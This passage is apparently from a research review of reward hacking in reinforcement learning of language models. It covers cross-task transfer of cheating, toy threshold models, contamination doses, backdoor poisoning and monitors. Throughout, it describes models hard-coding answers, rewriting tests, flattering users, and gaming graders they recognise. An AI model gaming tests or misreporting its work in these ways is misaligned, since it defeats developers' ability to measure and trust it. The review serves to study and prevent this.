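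The highest hack rates in the table may partly reflect damaged ability. Two of the three ordinary Countdown-Code runs collapsed during training, and the resulting models solved fewer LeetCode problems than the model they started from. The GRAFT models had nearly normal LeetCode scores before the deletion but still cheated in about 40% of attempts.

Ward and colleagues then tested the GRAFT models on five variants with changed prompts and formats. In one, the models could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, and they cheated by hard-coding in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% before RL. In the other four, the cheating rate differed from the pre-RL rate by no more than about two percentage points. The models could cheat in a way they hadn't used before, but their cheating mostly depended on a familiar format. The many formats in a frontier mix might reduce that dependence, but these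 experiments don't show whether they would.

### From code to conversation

A stronger test is whether learning to cheat at programming makes a model cheat in conversation, where it can't reuse the exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that it did in Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They trained copies of the model with three kinds of flawed reward and tested each copy on all three.

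In the coding task, the model could hard-code answers to visible tests or alter the checks. The grader in the chat task was a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it could reward sycophancy. The researchers measured sycophancy by checking whether the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The third flaw was a bias towards long answers. Each row below gives the hack rates on one test, with three training runs per setting.

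| Test | Before RL | Trained on code gaming | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 61.3% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 59.7% |
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 78.1% |

Training on code gaming increased sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although that training did not reward flattery. Training on sycophancy increased code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Effects this large are hard to explain if the model learned only programming tricks.

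When Beigi and colleagues trained on length bias, sycophancy and code gaming together, length bias rose to 78.1%, from 52.3% when they trained on it alone. Sycophancy and code gaming were both slightly lower than in the models trained on those flaws alone. Beigi and colleagues conclude that cheating in different areas reinforces itself, because training on all three produced higher hack rates than training on any one, but their figures support this only for length bias.

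Similar internal features in the reward model evidently don't predict which habits will spread. Sycophantic and long-winded answers looked almost the same inside the reward model, while code gaming formed a separate cluster. Detectors trained on one of the two similar flaws worked fairly well on the other, but poorly on code. Yet training on length bias increased sycophancy by only 5.6 points, about a quarter as much as training on code gaming did. These results are compatible because the detectors examined the reward model, not the model that learned to cheat.

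The study also lacks an important control, a copy of the model trained on the same coding problems with a grader it couldn't cheat. Beigi and colleagues compared the trained models only with the original. Long training on code alone can make a small model worse at conversation. A model that had forgotten some facts, or become less sure of them, might give in to a user more often without having learned anything about cheating. The control would show how much of the 22.5 points came from training on code alone.

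A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research also looked for transfer between very different exploits. Its 2025 paper, *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, introduced five "vulnerability games" and described the exploits that models learned in them as "generalizable skills". The 2026 version, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, has four games and claims only that exploits can transfer in "structured but limited ways".

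IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with four games that models could exploit. In one, the model graded its own answers and learned to call them correct when audits were rare. In another, it could edit a field containing its score. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and in the fourth, the model could limit its safe behavior to prompts written in the style of a test. The team used base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason step by step. Models that had learned one exploit generally used another straight away, and they generally discovered another more quickly when trained further.

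Training in one leaky environment may help a model learn the exploit in a second one sooner, even if the model doesn't yet cheat there. Most of the tests described so far wouldn't detect this head start, because the researchers stop training before they test. In a real training mix, the model keeps learning in every environment at once, and developers could easily mistake the resulting exploits for two independent discoveries.

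### Few controls and few clean tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov compared their trained models with untrained ones, so their results combine the effect of successful cheating with the general effects of RL. The general effects could matter, because OpenAI's o3 paid more attention to graders as training progressed even though successful hacks were very rare. Comparing the trained models with copies trained on the same tasks with the exploits closed would have separated the two effects.

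Golechha and colleagues did train copies that couldn't cheat for their tests of broader misalignment. One of their cheating Olmo-7B models had among the highest misalignment scores in the project, but the copy that couldn't cheat had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it was less clear how much of the score came from cheating. Running the same comparison on unfamiliar tasks with exploits would give better evidence of transfer and take relatively few resources.

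Nearly all these experiments share another limitation, which is that they trained models almost entirely on leaky environments. Every contest problem that Golechha and colleagues used allowed all three exploits, and every puzzle in Ward and colleagues' main experiment allowed the model to edit the test. Anthropic likewise trained a large model on 80 of its own flawed environments, after which the model was willing to tamper with its reward function in simulations. In a frontier mix, perhaps one environment in 20 is leaky, and the model spends most of its training on tasks where cheating fails and honest work may succeed. The experiments show that cheating can spread to tasks where it never earned reward, but not how much would spread if only a small share of the environments were leaky. Dividing their hack rates by 20 wouldn't give a sensible estimate.

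Some of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments did include clean tasks, where cheating earned no reward. In one version of Countdown-Code, half the prompts told the model that the test file was read-only and that only its expression would count. The model could keep learning to solve those puzzles honestly even while it cheated on the rest. Similarly, in the original version of a list-sorting task for SmolLM2, the clean half of the prompts included an instruction to reply with only the sorted list. When the researchers removed this instruction, the clean prompts differed only in that their lists began with the largest number. The model didn't pick up on this and tried to cheat on clean prompts too. Once it stopped making honest attempts, there were no honest successes to reinforce, so it never learned to sort.

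## Why reward in one environment changes behaviour in another

A language model uses one set of weights for every task. When a cheat earns reward in a coding environment, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that cheat more likely, and the model then uses the adjusted weights for mathematics and office work too. How far the cheat spreads depends on how similarly the model treats the other tasks and on whether cheating loses reward in them.

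*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how RL can collapse a model's range of strategies, derives a formula for the effect of training on one prompt on the answers to another. Without a weighting factor and a noise term, it is

Δπ(i | Q) ≈ η · π(i | Q) · Σⱼ π(j | Q′) · K(i, j) · A(j).

Here π(i | Q) is the probability of answer i to prompt Q, Q′ is the prompt used for the update, η is the learning rate and A(j) is the advantage of answer j. K(i, j) measures how much a weight change that favours answer j also favours answer i. If training reinforces searching the repository's history during a Django repair, K is probably large for the same search during a pytest repair and close to zero for a step in a geometry proof.

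The formula also includes the current probability of the answer. If a model searches the history in one attempt in 10,000 on some task, doubling that rate only raises it to one in 5,000. Transfer can therefore go on for a long time before a test detects it.

### A toy model with a threshold

The simple calculation below gives a rough idea of how many leaky environments it takes for cheating to spread. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any published paper.

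Suppose a share p of the training mix is leaky. The model can't tell leaky environments from clean ones, so it cheats with the same probability h in all of them. A cheat earns 1 in a leaky environment and 0 in a clean one, while honest work earns s on average in both. The expected reward is

p[h + (1 − h)s] + (1 − p)(1 − h)s = ph + (1 − h)s.

Expected reward is p, the leaky share, if the model always cheats and s, the honest success rate, if it never does. The slope of expected reward in the cheating rate h is p − s, so training increases cheating if p is larger than s and reduces it if p is smaller.

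The simplest group-relative update leads to the same threshold. On average, a cheat scores 1 − s more than honest work in leaky environments and s less in clean ones. Weighting each difference by that environment type's share of the mix gives p(1 − s) − (1 − p)s, which is again p − s. The term (1 − p)s discourages cheating and comes entirely from honest successes in clean environments. If every honest attempt at a clean task fails, a failed cheat scores no worse than the other attempts, so the task does not discourage cheating.

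| Honest success rate (s) | Cheating grows if the leaky share is above | Slope with 5% of the mix leaky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.15 |
| 0.02 | 2% | +0.03 |

When 5% of the training mix is leaky (p = 0.05), cheating dies out if honest work succeeds half or a fifth of the time (s = 0.5 or 0.2), but takes over if honest work succeeds only 2% of the time (s = 0.02). In replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection, the odds of cheating grow or shrink exponentially at a rate proportional to p − s, so cheating would decline 15 times as fast at s = 0.5 as it would grow at s = 0.02.

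### Hard tasks lower the threshold

Developers want tasks near the limit of what a model can do, because it learns little from tasks it always passes. Using harder tasks also makes cheating more competitive with honest work. In the toy model, if honest attempts passed each clean task only once in 64 tries, cheating would be competitive with about 1.6% of tasks leaky.

In practice, leaky tasks may be harder or easier than clean ones. If honest work succeeds at a rate s_L in leaky environments and s_C in clean ones, cheating grows when

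p(1 − s_L) > (1 − p)s_C.

If honest work passes half the time on clean tasks but never on leaky ones, the threshold falls from half of the mix to a third. If honest work passes only 2% of the time on clean tasks but 90% of the time on leaky ones, the threshold rises from 2% to about 17%, because cheating adds little where honest work nearly always passes. Making the clean tasks easier would discourage cheating more, but the model would learn less from them.

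### Habits that cost nothing

Some habits don't lower the reward in clean environments. If a habit adds b to the reward in leaky environments and lowers it by c in clean ones, the slope is pb − (1 − p)c, where p is the share of environments that are leaky. When c is zero, the slope is positive for any p above zero. The habit of writing a note to an absent reviewer could therefore spread from a handful of environments, as long as no grader penalises it.

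The note might spread very slowly, though. If 1% of the mix rewards the note and the note adds 0.1 to the reward there, the slope is 0.001, a thirtieth of the slope for cheating in the last row of the table. Losing about 0.001 reward per episode in the other environments would cancel it, and a small length penalty might be enough to do this.

More worryingly, a model can lose almost no reward by cheating if it tries the task honestly first and cheats only when that fails. In a clean environment, it would have earned nothing after failing anyway. With 5% of the mix leaky and an honest success rate of 0.5, the slope for this habit is +0.025, compared with −0.45 for cheating from the start.

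Cheating only after honest work fails requires the model to detect failure, because replacing a good solution with a cheat loses reward in clean environments. With these numbers, the habit still increases reward overall if the model wrongly replaces fewer than about 5% of its good solutions. This may help explain why all 13 models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on the harder tasks. Training in clean environments can teach a model not to cheat instead of working, but does much less to stop it cheating after honest work has failed.

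### When the model can tell environments apart

If the model can tell leaky environments from clean ones, it can learn a separate cheating rate for each kind. The slope is p(1 − s) for cheating in leaky environments and −(1 − p)s for cheating in clean ones. Cheating then increases in leaky environments, even if only one environment in a thousand is leaky, and decreases in clean ones. There is no longer a threshold, and cheating no longer transfers from leaky environments to clean ones.

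Ward and colleagues' small experiments fit both cases. A model kept solving the clean puzzles honestly when the prompts labelled them. In the list-sorting task, only the order of the numbers marked the clean prompts, and a model tried to cheat on all of them. The toy model predicts the second result if the sorting model started out sorting fewer than half of its lists correctly.

Most environments in a frontier mix will lie somewhere in between. Let k be the similarity between leaky and clean environments, with 0 meaning that training in one has no effect on the other and 1 meaning that the model can't tell them apart. If cheating is equally common in both at the start, it grows in the clean ones when

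kp(1 − s) > (1 − p)s.

With 5% of the mix leaky and s = 0.02, this requires a similarity above about 0.39. With s = 0.2, even a similarity of 1 isn't enough.

The model never loses reward for cheating in an environment outside the training mix, so the only pressure against cheating there is what it carries over from clean environments. If 5% of the training mix is leaky and s = 0.2, cheating would increase in an unfamiliar environment that is more than 4.75 times as similar to the leaky environments as to the clean ones. A model could therefore behave honestly in every clean environment its developer monitors during training and still cheat on a new task that resembles the leaky ones.

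In a forum note in *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) describes how a developer might accidentally make environments harder for a model to tell apart. Puria suggests that current models satisfy the literal requirements of automated graders, and that this habit stays partly confined because the models can recognise when such a grader is scoring them. Some have proposed removing general knowledge about oversight from the training data to curb score-seeking. Puria worries that training would still reward the habit, but that the model would link it less closely to automated graders and carry it into work judged by people.

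Puria offers this as one possible scenario, not the most likely one. It is at least consistent with Anthropic's observation that Mythos 5's awareness of graders grew mainly in environments with easily exploited judges. Removing knowledge of specific training environments seems safer to Puria, because the model would be less likely to recognise a chance to seek score there.

### What makes environments similar

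Similarity is a single number in the toy model, but real tasks can resemble each other in their subject, file layout, grader or prompt. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, and found that salient features drove what carried over to more than 250 unfamiliar environments. If cheating works the same way, a model that learns to cheat when tests are editable may cheat wherever it sees an editable test, whatever the program is for. Ward and colleagues' results give this some support, because their models' cheating mostly depended on a familiar format.

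Legitimate skills also spread unevenly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of reasoning task, separately and together. The models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other domains, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. They attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics, coding and science far more heavily. By analogy, an exploit that is common in pretraining text, such as hard-coding an expected answer, might spread more easily than one that depends on an obscure tool, though Cheng and colleagues didn't study cheating.

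One possible way to predict transfer is to compare the changes that different tasks make to a model's weights. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a small set of added weights separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. It averaged about 0.00001 for RL, compared with 0.1 or more for SFT. On that evidence, RL on one task should hardly affect the others.

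RL on a single task still raised accuracy on the untrained tasks by 2.3 percentage points on average. Training on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, while training on code slightly lowered mathematics accuracy. The gain in science is larger than the margin of error, though some of the smaller differences are not. Different changes to the weights can apparently produce similar changes in behaviour, so a cosine near zero doesn't show that a cheat will stay in the environment where the model learned it.

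In Zhu and colleagues' theory, anything that all the attempts at a prompt have in common cancels out of a group-relative update, because the advantages add up to zero. If every attempt opens the same files and writes Python, the update doesn't reinforce either habit. It reinforces what distinguishes the attempts that scored well from those that scored badly. Applying this to a leaky environment where honest attempts fail, the difference is largely between cheating and honest work. Two environments on unrelated subjects might therefore reinforce something similar if their cheats differ from honest work in a similar way, for instance if both involve checking the grader before starting.

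Comparing gradients during mixed training also has problems. A gradient is the direction in which an update would change the weights to raise the reward. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), gradients from different domains were aligned in nine of 16 replicates, but the update that followed could still substantially damage performance on a task. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that conflicts between chat and mathematics varied considerably between modules of the network, so a single figure for the whole network could miss this variation.

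The second paper proposes removing the conflicting parts of the gradients within each module. This is meant to preserve skills, but it might also preserve cheating if some of the training environments have leaks. Gradients from leaky environments push the model towards cheating and those from clean environments push it away, so the method would remove this conflict. If the clean environments would otherwise have outweighed the leaky ones, removing the conflict might protect the cheating. This risk is only an inference from how the method works.

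Training on a mix of domains can help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others, even within one subject. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three. Reward hacking learned in one environment might spread to other tasks just as unevenly.

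Model size may matter as well. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measured the overlap between the gradient from ordinary language modelling and the direction of a rare task that the researchers had added. The average cosine was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and less than 0.0001 in one with a billion. If RL behaves similarly, experiments on tiny models may overstate how much tasks accidentally interfere with each other in larger ones. But a larger model may also detect the same kind of shortcut in two very different tasks, so these figures don't imply that large models transfer cheats less.

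### Many leaks, one habit

The toy model treats all cheats as one habit. In practice, each leaky environment may need its own exploit. Suppose 50 environments each make up 0.1% of the mix, and each has a different exploit. With an honest success rate of 2%, none of these exploits could spread on its own if the model couldn't tell the environments apart. But a general habit of working out how the grader scores an attempt, and then exploiting that, could earn reward in all 50. If this habit worked as reliably as the separate exploits, its leaky share would be the combined 5%, which is above the threshold.

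*Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores a similar idea in more detail using a mathematical model. It divides an AI model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Practice improves both approaches, and practice in one environment also helps in others, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. In the simulations, reasoning about reward could take over even if it was rare at the start, if training included enough different environments. The rarer it was, the more environments were needed. This result assumed that reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills.

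The post's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do it while thinking about reward. A commenter adds that the analysis should account for the effort of reasoning about the grader. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in each environment, a model may do better to spend that effort improving the skill. The commenter also points out that arithmetic generalises widely without being reward-seeking. Training on varied environments could therefore help honest work too, by raising success rates across the mix and with them the threshold for cheating.

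Yudelson and Ivanov's results give the hypothesis only limited support, because their coding environments, though varied, seemed to teach mainly a set of software tricks. A mix that also included office work, science and conversation would be a better test.

### Exploration, detection and practice

A cheat has to occur before training can reinforce it. With Xiaomi's batch of about 25,000 episodes and a leaky share of 5%, each step includes about 1,250 leaky episodes. A cheat with a probability of one in 10,000 would occur in those episodes about once every eight steps. Under replicator dynamics, it would also take twice as long to reach half of all attempts as a cheat that began at 1%. The threshold determines whether cheating grows or shrinks, but a run may end before the cheating becomes noticeable.

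The effect of reward depends partly on the starting model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among patterns of thought that differ in their initial likelihood. A pattern becomes more likely if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, but if two patterns are equally successful, the one that was more likely at the start has an advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrate a similar "rich-get-richer" effect. SFT on a few cheating examples could therefore determine which exploit spreads, even if several would earn the same reward.

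If a monitor catches a fraction d of cheats in leaky environments and gives them no reward, the slope becomes p(1 − d) − s. With s = 0.02, catching 90% of cheats raises the threshold from 2% of the mix to 20%. The monitor would have less effect on a habit that loses no reward in clean environments, because if it only cancels the reward for the cheats it catches, the ones it misses still reinforce the habit.

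The honest success rate, s, also changes during training. Honest practice may raise s above p, the leaky share of the mix, and cheating that grew early in the run may decline. But a model that cheats in nearly every attempt gets little honest practice, so s may stay low. Suppose 10% of the mix is leaky and honest practice could raise s from 2% to 40%. The outcome depends on whether s passes 10% before the model is cheating in nearly every attempt. Two runs on the same mix could therefore end very differently, and one measurement at the end wouldn't show why. To find out whether real models have such a threshold, researchers need hack rates from several runs with different leaky shares.

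### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Researchers are now trying to measure these pressures in actual training runs. Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal, quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during RL. The researchers tested it across several RL pipelines. Apollo Research argues that discussion of the subject relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common would let developers address the cause.

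To explain transfer, a developer has to separate changes in behaviour caused by an environment's own rewards from changes carried over from other environments. The rewards from an ordinary training run are enough for a rough start. Suppose the share of attempts in environment B that include notes to a reviewer rises from 2% to 10%. The developer can compare the rewards for attempts at the same prompts with and without notes. If attempts with notes average 0.55 and those without average 0.50, B's own grader may have caused the rise.

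If the attempts with notes average only 0.48, B's rewards were discouraging the notes, so the pressure to write them probably came from outside B. Training in B could still have produced that pressure by reinforcing a related habit, such as writing longer comments. Only a matching run without the suspected environments could rule that out.

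## Dose-response data: how little contamination is enough

A dose-response curve for leaky environments would require several training runs that differ only in the share of leaky environments. Most published experiments vary something else, such as the number of cheats a model imitates before RL or how often an exploit is rewarded. The best-known result, that about 1% contamination is enough, comes from the Countdown-Code experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, where the 1% is a share of the imitation examples, not of the environments.

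### Cheating examples before RL

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini for Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter examples this way, but the filter checked only the proxy reward, so it kept solutions in which o4-mini had rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer. These cheats made up about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190.

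Only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without these examples. With them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. The same dose was enough for some models but not others, and size alone doesn't explain the difference.

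The most convincing comparison is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the cheats from its examples and repeated the training, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout RL and its true reward settled at about 0.78. For this model, about 190 examples out of 15,599 made the difference between almost no cheating and almost constant cheating.

The researchers also built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and trained three small models on each. In all three models, cheating took off later at 5% than at the higher doses. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every dose, so the dose affected only how quickly it got there. At the 5% dose, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while at the two higher doses both reached between 45% and 52%.

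These curves have no point at 0% cheats, because Khalifa and colleagues don't report a run with 2,000 clean examples. This matters for Qwen2.5-3B, which cheated in about 60% of attempts after RL with no imitation examples, so fine-tuning on a set with 5% cheats seems to have reduced its cheating. The 1,900 honest solutions in that set may have taught it to solve more puzzles, which would leave it less to gain from cheating.

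Khalifa and colleagues attribute the differences to the proportion of cheats, since the size of the set was fixed. But the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400, so this comparison can't separate the two. The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the number of cheats isn't all that matters. With about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, the model cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, but with only 100 among 2,000, it cheated in about 80%. This isn't a clean test, because the larger set also gave the model much more practice at honest solutions.

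In all these runs, every puzzle used for RL was leaky. The experiments show that a few bad examples can prepare a model to exploit an environment where cheating is always rewarded. They are a good reason to filter imitation data carefully, but they don't show how many leaky environments a training mix can safely contain.

### Cheating on ordinary programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on harder problems from LeetCode. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they aren't comparable with hack rates over all attempts.

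| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCode, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B's rate on HumanEval was still only 3% after fine-tuning, so most of its increase came during RL. In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find a number's largest divisor other than itself. Its solution returned 1 for every input, with a comment explaining that this would make the test pass.

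On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by rewriting the test, whereas the cheating on HumanEval involved hard-coding answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than one technique. But they instructed their monitor, GPT-5-nano, to flag copied test values and hard-coded answers, so it may not have counted rewritten tests. When Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzle and gave it HumanEval in a similar format, most of its cheating consisted of writing tests that always pass. The apparent change of method may therefore partly reflect the monitor's instructions.

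The researchers also compared the monitor's labels with human ones. Agreement ranged from 75% to 97%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. For Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, they report 75% agreement on HumanEval and a kappa of 0.70, but with a yes-or-no label, 75% agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.53. The annotators may have used more than two categories, or the table may contain an error. The rise from 3% to 38% is too large for this discrepancy to matter much, but smaller differences between models are less certain.

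### Penalties, warnings and clean examples

Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from cheating after it had imitated the contaminated examples. One was a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 1 − p. Larger penalties worked better, but all three brought the hack rate below 20% and let honest performance keep improving.

A penalised cheat still earns more than a failed attempt, so if no attempt in a group solves the puzzle honestly, even a cheat that earns only 0.25 has a positive advantage. In the original GRPO, scaling the advantages would also largely cancel the penalty in such a group. The penalty probably worked because the model could solve many of the puzzles honestly, so it might work less well on harder tasks.

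The penalty's effect carried over to other problems. As the penalty increased, the hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This strengthens the evidence for transfer, because a model trained on the same examples and puzzles cheated much less on HumanEval when cheating on the puzzles earned less reward. The 15% on HumanEval is still well above the original 3%. The imitation examples may account for some of the difference, as may the reward that cheats still earned despite the penalty.

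Adding warnings to the prompt reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but harmed honest performance. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter warning and settled near 0.4 with the milder one. Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the model is told to use the loophole during training and that instruction is removed for the test. The model cheated in nearly every training attempt but hardly at all in the test. Honest performance fell early in training and then partly recovered.

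Removing the cheats before fine-tuning gave the best honest performance. This requires checking every example against the true reward, but only once, whereas the penalty requires a detector throughout RL. A detector is easy to build for Countdown-Code because every cheat involves a forbidden change to a file, but many cheats in a frontier mix leave no such obvious trace.

### Count or proportion

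Other research suggests that the number of bad examples can matter more than their proportion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted malicious documents in the data to create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

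Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their much smaller models needed a higher concentration of bad examples. But Souly and colleagues' smallest models had only 600 million parameters, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The nature of the clean data may matter more. Ordinary documents seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. In Countdown-Code, the honest examples answer the same kind of prompt as the cheating examples, so each one makes cheating a little less likely.

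In a large training mix, it matters whether the risk depends on the proportion of leaky environments or on their number. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, 20 of them leaky, and adds 9,000 clean ones. The leaky share falls from 2% to 0.2%. This makes the mix much safer if the risk depends on the proportion. If it depends on the number, the 20 leaky environments are about as dangerous as before, and the developer has to find them. If 2% of the new environments are leaky too, the share stays at 2% but the number rises to 200.

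RL complicates this because the model returns to leaky environments many times. If 0.2% of the episodes in a batch of 25,000 are leaky, the model sees about 50 of them per step. If it successfully cheats in a tenth of those, it earns reward for cheating 500 times in 100 steps. A small leaky share can therefore reinforce cheating many times in a long run, although a rewarded episode isn't equivalent to a poisoned document. If the model can recognise the leaky environments, training on clean ones may do little to discourage cheating in the leaky ones, just as training on ordinary documents does little to remove a backdoor.

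### Changing how widely one exploit pays

The closest thing to a dose-response curve for the leaky share comes from a tiny model. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each problem to the same one for all 64. This raised the share of problems on which a particular wrong answer was rewarded from 1/64 to 100%, without changing the grader's error rate.

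Before RL, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the answers that earned reward. Li and colleagues then trained copies of the model with GRPO. This share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, and rose by about 66 points when the same wrong answer earned reward on every problem. It stayed level when a wrong answer earned reward on about 27% of problems. With plain gradient descent, a simpler training method, it stayed level at only 7% of problems, so the safe amount of contamination varied with the training method even in one tiny environment.

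Li and colleagues also gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that training on one problem couldn't affect the others. The hack rate then hardly depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. This is unusually direct evidence that shared weights carry the effect from one prompt to another. In their simplified theory, the threshold is the point where the share of problems accepting the wrong answer equals the model's pass rate, much like the toy model's threshold. They warn that this threshold doesn't predict where the final results cross zero.

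The result also depended on where the model already gave the wrong answer. In the first experiment, fine-tuning had taught it to give that answer mainly on problems where it would be accepted, so training on the other problems did little to discourage it. In a second experiment, the model started out giving the answer about equally often on all problems. RL then made it give the answer less often, even when the answer was accepted on half the problems. Clean environments seem to discourage an exploit only if the model tries it there, which may be why the proportion of contaminated environments matters in some experiments and not in others.

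The number of flaws was also a poor guide to which repairs would help most. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from the grader. One removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted only on single problems. After training, the model was up to 38 percentage points more accurate with the first repair than with the second, though the difference was only 8 points at the lower learning rate. The rewards during training looked good after either repair, so a developer watching them wouldn't have noticed the difference in accuracy.

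### Changing how often an exploit pays

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on two full language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The models had to add and subtract decimals. The flawed grader accepted any answer containing a chosen word, even if the arithmetic was wrong.

Both words always earned full reward. When the word was "python", both models learned to write code and invent its output instead of calculating. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 0.6% for Qwen and 2.0% for OLMo, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% after training with a correct grader. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of ordinary calculations and still learned some arithmetic, reaching 64.3% and 54.3%.

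Egashira and colleagues then made "python" earn the undeserved reward only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. Honest attempts earned about 0.2 at the start of training and about 0.9 by the end of a clean run, so they probably began to earn more than the less reliable exploit before the models had learned to depend on it.

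In another test, the researchers alternated between the flawed grader and a correct one. With "python", using the correct grader on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on every second step prevented it. With the less harmful flaws, one step in ten was enough for the models to learn the arithmetic fairly well.

However, in most of these runs the models kept producing whatever triggered the flawed grader, even as they learned to answer correctly. The correct grader didn't lower the reward for including the trigger, so nothing discouraged it. Adding clean environments to a training mix could similarly restore honest performance without removing the habit of cheating. A developer who measured only accuracy might think the problem had gone away.

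Ward and colleagues tested a half-clean version of Countdown-Code. Even training with no intervention reached about the same honest performance on it as the other methods, whereas two of three such runs had collapsed when trained on leaky puzzles alone. Because the clean puzzles were labelled, the comparison is better evidence about preserving skills than about preventing cheating.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, reaches the compatible conclusion that the structure of the errors determines whether learning slows, stalls or collapses, while their rate determines how severe the effect is within each case. Reporting the leaky share without describing the exploits therefore leaves out much of what a developer needs to know.

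### How rare a cheat can be at the start

The starting frequency of an exploit can also serve as a dose. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the bonus word was "forgotten", it appeared in 7.81% of stories before RL and in half of them after 11 steps. When it was "Tuesday", it appeared in 0.16% of stories at first, reached 47.7% by step 100, and was still rising.

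The researchers reasonably conclude that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe. However, the starting rates are imprecise. All six match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so 0.16% may mean that "Tuesday" appeared in just one story. Adding a word also does little to reduce the reward, whereas a failed cheat in a clean environment can lower it. The experiment shows that RL can find a rare habit, but not that every rare exploit would survive in a mixed training run.

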